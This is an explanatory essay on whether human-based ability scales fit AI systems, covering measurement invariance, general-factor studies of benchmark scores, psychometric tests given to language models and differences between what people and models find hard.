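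Reasoning effort matters more under the strict rule, which requires success on all 16 attempts. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score under that rule rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its chance of succeeding at least once stayed close to 100%.

These figures don't show that people are more consistent. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than any of the top 12 models scored on a single attempt. Each person tried each question only once, so there is no human figure for 16 attempts. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it, so the scores are weak evidence of how often these models fail at ordinary simple tasks.

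### Which people, which system and which tools

The scales differ in whom they compare AI with. DeepMind's 2023 levels use adults who have the relevant skill, and the CHC-based score uses a well-educated adult. ADeLe's levels are each meant to reflect a share of the world's population, with about a tenth as many people succeeding at each level as at the one below.

Peter Romero and colleagues tried to check that ratio in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They took questions that people had already answered in school surveys and reasoning tests, and had a language model rate the questions' demands. Language models then estimated, from the original sample's results, how many people worldwide would succeed. Each extra level divided the share of people who succeed by about 17 for attention and about 5 for knowledge, while for comprehension the share hardly fell. On these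 figures, for every person who can answer a level 4 attention question, about 4,900 can answer a level 1 question. For knowledge, the number is only about 130. GPT-4o's 3.90 averages attention and comprehension together, so it has no clear meaning as a share of people.

The factors are unreliable. The researchers tested the method by having language models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by only three or four percentage points. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the language models made the estimates worse. With an error of even three points, the method cannot distinguish a question that one person in 100 can answer from one that only one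 in 1,000 can. The study gives good reason to doubt that ADeLe's levels are equally spaced across abilities, but its factors are not yet accurate enough to correct them.

The scales also differ in what they count as "the system". The OECD bases its level 2 in problem solving on programs that follow explicit rules, although the language models of 2024 met some requirements of level 3. The CHC-based score excludes external tools, whereas DeepMind's 2026 framework includes tools built into a product. Burnell and colleagues concede that including tools is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

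The range of abilities a scale covers affects some models' scores more than others'. Three of the ten CHC domains resemble what ADeLe's four cover: reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-4 earned 10 of the 30 points in those three, or 33%, close to its total of 27%. GPT-5 earned 27 of the 30, or 90%, but only 57% overall. A text-only scale would make GPT-5 look much closer to human level than the CHC-based score does, mostly because it would leave out memory, sound and images.

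### What it takes for a score to mean the same thing

Suppose the designers agreed on a success rate, a reference group and a set of tools. A human scale would still assume that a score means the same thing in a machine as in a person. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. In the usual model, the score x on a question is

x = τ + λξ + ε

where ξ is the hidden ability, λ is how strongly the score rises with that ability, τ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is noise.

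Suppose English and French speakers who are equally good at arithmetic take a test of word problems written in English. The French speakers score lower on every question, so their τ is lower. If λ is the same in both groups, a given gain in arithmetic still adds the same number of points, so a researcher can compare the groups' progress but not their levels. If λ also differs, the researcher can't compare their progress either.

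An assessor can say that an AI system is at the 90th percentile of adults only if both τ and λ match between people and machines. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that unless this is checked first, nobody can interpret a model's result on a psychological or educational test as equivalent to a person's. Tracking AI over time requires less because it doesn't compare models with people, but the test must still work the same way for old and new models.

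### One general factor or human-like abilities

We can partly check whether human scales fit AI by seeing whether test scores group together in machines as they do in people. Many leaderboards treat every benchmark as a measure of a separate ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) calls a naive assumption. The opposite view is that a single general factor underlies performance on all benchmarks.

The first studies found different factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a 2023 analysis of 29 models found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A later study found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in results, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

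Recent work points to one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% in another data set, with up to three factors distinguishable from chance.

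The general factor's share is typically 40% to 60% in people, according to David Krakauer in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A larger share in AI doesn't necessarily mean that models have more "general intelligence". Scores also rise together because newer models tend to be better at everything, just as older children tend to be both taller and better at reading. Krakauer therefore removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the larger share in AI, and shared training data could explain more.

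Krakauer also reports that the share fell to 64% among models released from September 2024, when models that reason step by step arrived. But this figure comes from only four models. Three components always account for all the variation among four models, so the drop is weak evidence that the general factor is breaking up.

With the general factor removed, the pattern that remains does not look much like a list of human abilities. Competition mathematics grouped with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic with programming, whereas a psychologist would probably have put the two kinds of mathematics together. The leftover correlations were mostly negative and averaged −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. However, removing the general factor would produce nearly the same average even without specialisation. The five benchmarks had almost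 equal weight in that factor, so once it is removed, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero. A model above zero on some benchmarks must be below it on others, which gives an average correlation of around −0.25.

Only the pattern across pairs of tests is informative, and it differs between studies. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports one general factor, but after accounting for that factor it finds a positive correlation between school arithmetic and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, whereas Krakauer finds a negative one.

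These studies give little support for dividing AI capability into the ten or so broad abilities that psychologists find in people. Ability profiles can still be useful, because they show weaknesses that all models share, which factor analysis misses. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

### Human tests given to language models

The same score on a single test can have different causes. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, and ran pilots with up to 11 volunteers. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already searched. People scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version. When they could see a record of their moves, their average over all versions rose from 0.90 to 0.98, so their main difficulty had been memory.

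The models had that record from the start, and several still scored near zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text added no new information about the state of the game. A score of 0.63 would suggest a poor memory in a person, but in GPT-5 it reflects trouble using what a picture shows. Format also mattered in the pattern puzzles. People solved 81% of them as pictures and about 44% as text, whereas the models did better with text.

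The researchers also compared which versions of the tests each model and each person found hard. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with people matched this (0.79) and GPT-5's was close (0.72), but those of the other eight models were near zero or negative. This suggests, tentatively given how few people and models were tested, that a human test may suit some models better than others. If so, an assessor would need to recheck invariance for each new generation of models.

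Personality questionnaires have transferred badly to language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which three models took a standard test of five personality traits. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, as if someone claimed to be both talkative and quiet, and their answers did not form the five groups found in people. The usual check of whether answers are consistent with each other could still give a good score despite these problems.

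Scores can also vary with the language of the test. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), which covers eight languages, scores in 43 of 112 categories differed from the English ones by between 5% and 20.2%. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some were negatively correlated with it.

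This evidence counts against using questionnaires to measure a model's tendencies, such as a willingness to take risks, because a model can agree with two opposite statements about itself. It bears less on ability scales, since a model can't earn marks in arithmetic by agreeing with everything.

### Whether easy for people means easy for machines

Human-based levels rest on the assumption that what is harder for people is also harder for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* compares the two directly. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions. They did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76% correct) and best on vision (84%). The 18 models, tested on the questions that survived later checks, did best on mathematics and rule-following (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the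 hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

The way the researchers chose the questions may exaggerate this reversal. They required that at least one model fail each question. An arithmetic question probably has to be tricky to make a model fail, which makes it hard for people too, whereas in vision a plain picture of overlapping keys may be enough. A random sample of everyday tasks might show a weaker reversal or none.

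Other evidence shows that tasks that are harder for people can also be harder for AI. Romero and colleagues cite earlier work on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which models failed more often on the items that people found harder. Zhou and colleagues found that success tended to fall as demand rose on most of their dimensions. These results are compatible with the exam's. People and AI can find the same items harder within one kind of task, as when numbers with more digits are harder to add, yet differ on which of two kinds is harder, such as adding numbers or counting keys. A higher level within one domain can therefore mean greater difficulty for AI, even though level 3 in vision may be harder for AI than level 4 in mathematics.

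Faulty questions can also make a machine look weak where it isn't. Kelly and colleagues started their audit with 251 question families in which at least three of four people had solved the original question. They removed 115, or 46%, for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. Searching for questions that models fail probably selects for faulty ones, since a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Benchmarks that are checked less thoroughly may contain many more faulty questions.

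Benchmark labels can also be misleading. Many of the 20 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues examined either covered a narrow range of difficulty in the ability they were supposed to measure or also tested other abilities. In the analysis of 156 models, scores on all ten benchmarks correlated strongly with the general factor. Separate leaderboard columns for reasoning, knowledge and coding may therefore all be measuring overall strength.

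### Human scales or AI-native ones

The best argument for human scales is that people can use them. A hospital manager who reads that a model handles undergraduate-level questions in medicine has some idea of what to compare it with, and the OECD can subtract AI's level from the level a job requires only because both are on the same scale. A score on a factor extracted from 156 models gives the manager no such reference point and can't be subtracted from a job's requirements.

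Romero and colleagues add that using a human unit does not have to imply a human mechanism. Their example is horsepower, which Watt's customers could relate to animals they knew and which now applies to mills and light bulbs. But horsepower works because a horse and an engine deliver the same physical quantity. Tests of invariance are meant to determine whether "attention" is the same quantity in a person and a language model.

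Some human categories seem to fit AI poorly. Zhou and colleagues regard working memory and processing speed as not very insightful for AI, yet the CHC-based score gives them 20 of its 100 points. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that parts of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems. They also think these systems probably have processes that people lack, and a list of human faculties would miss those processes.

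An AI-native scale would start from what is hard for machines. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) takes this approach to questionnaires, looking for the dimensions that distinguish models instead of assuming those that distinguish people. Some evidence suggests that models share their own order of difficulty. In the families of *Humanity's First Exam* that at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt in each family accounted for 61% of the failures, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and there were few failures on the other three.

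However, this order depends on the models of a particular year. If developers improve how models see overlapping objects, a task at the top of an AI-native scale could drop to the bottom, and old and new levels would no longer be comparable. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to factors extracted from a population of models, and it applies equally to difficulty rankings.

A scale can avoid both problems by describing what a task demands in words that people understand, then measuring human and machine success at each level separately. Kelly and colleagues come close to this by having people and models attempt the same original questions under similar conditions. Such a scale would show that counting overlapping keys is easy for people and hard for a given model, without combining the two results into one number. It would take more work, because people have to take every test, and evaluators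 could no longer simply call a system "human-level" in a domain where the order of task difficulty differs between people and machines.
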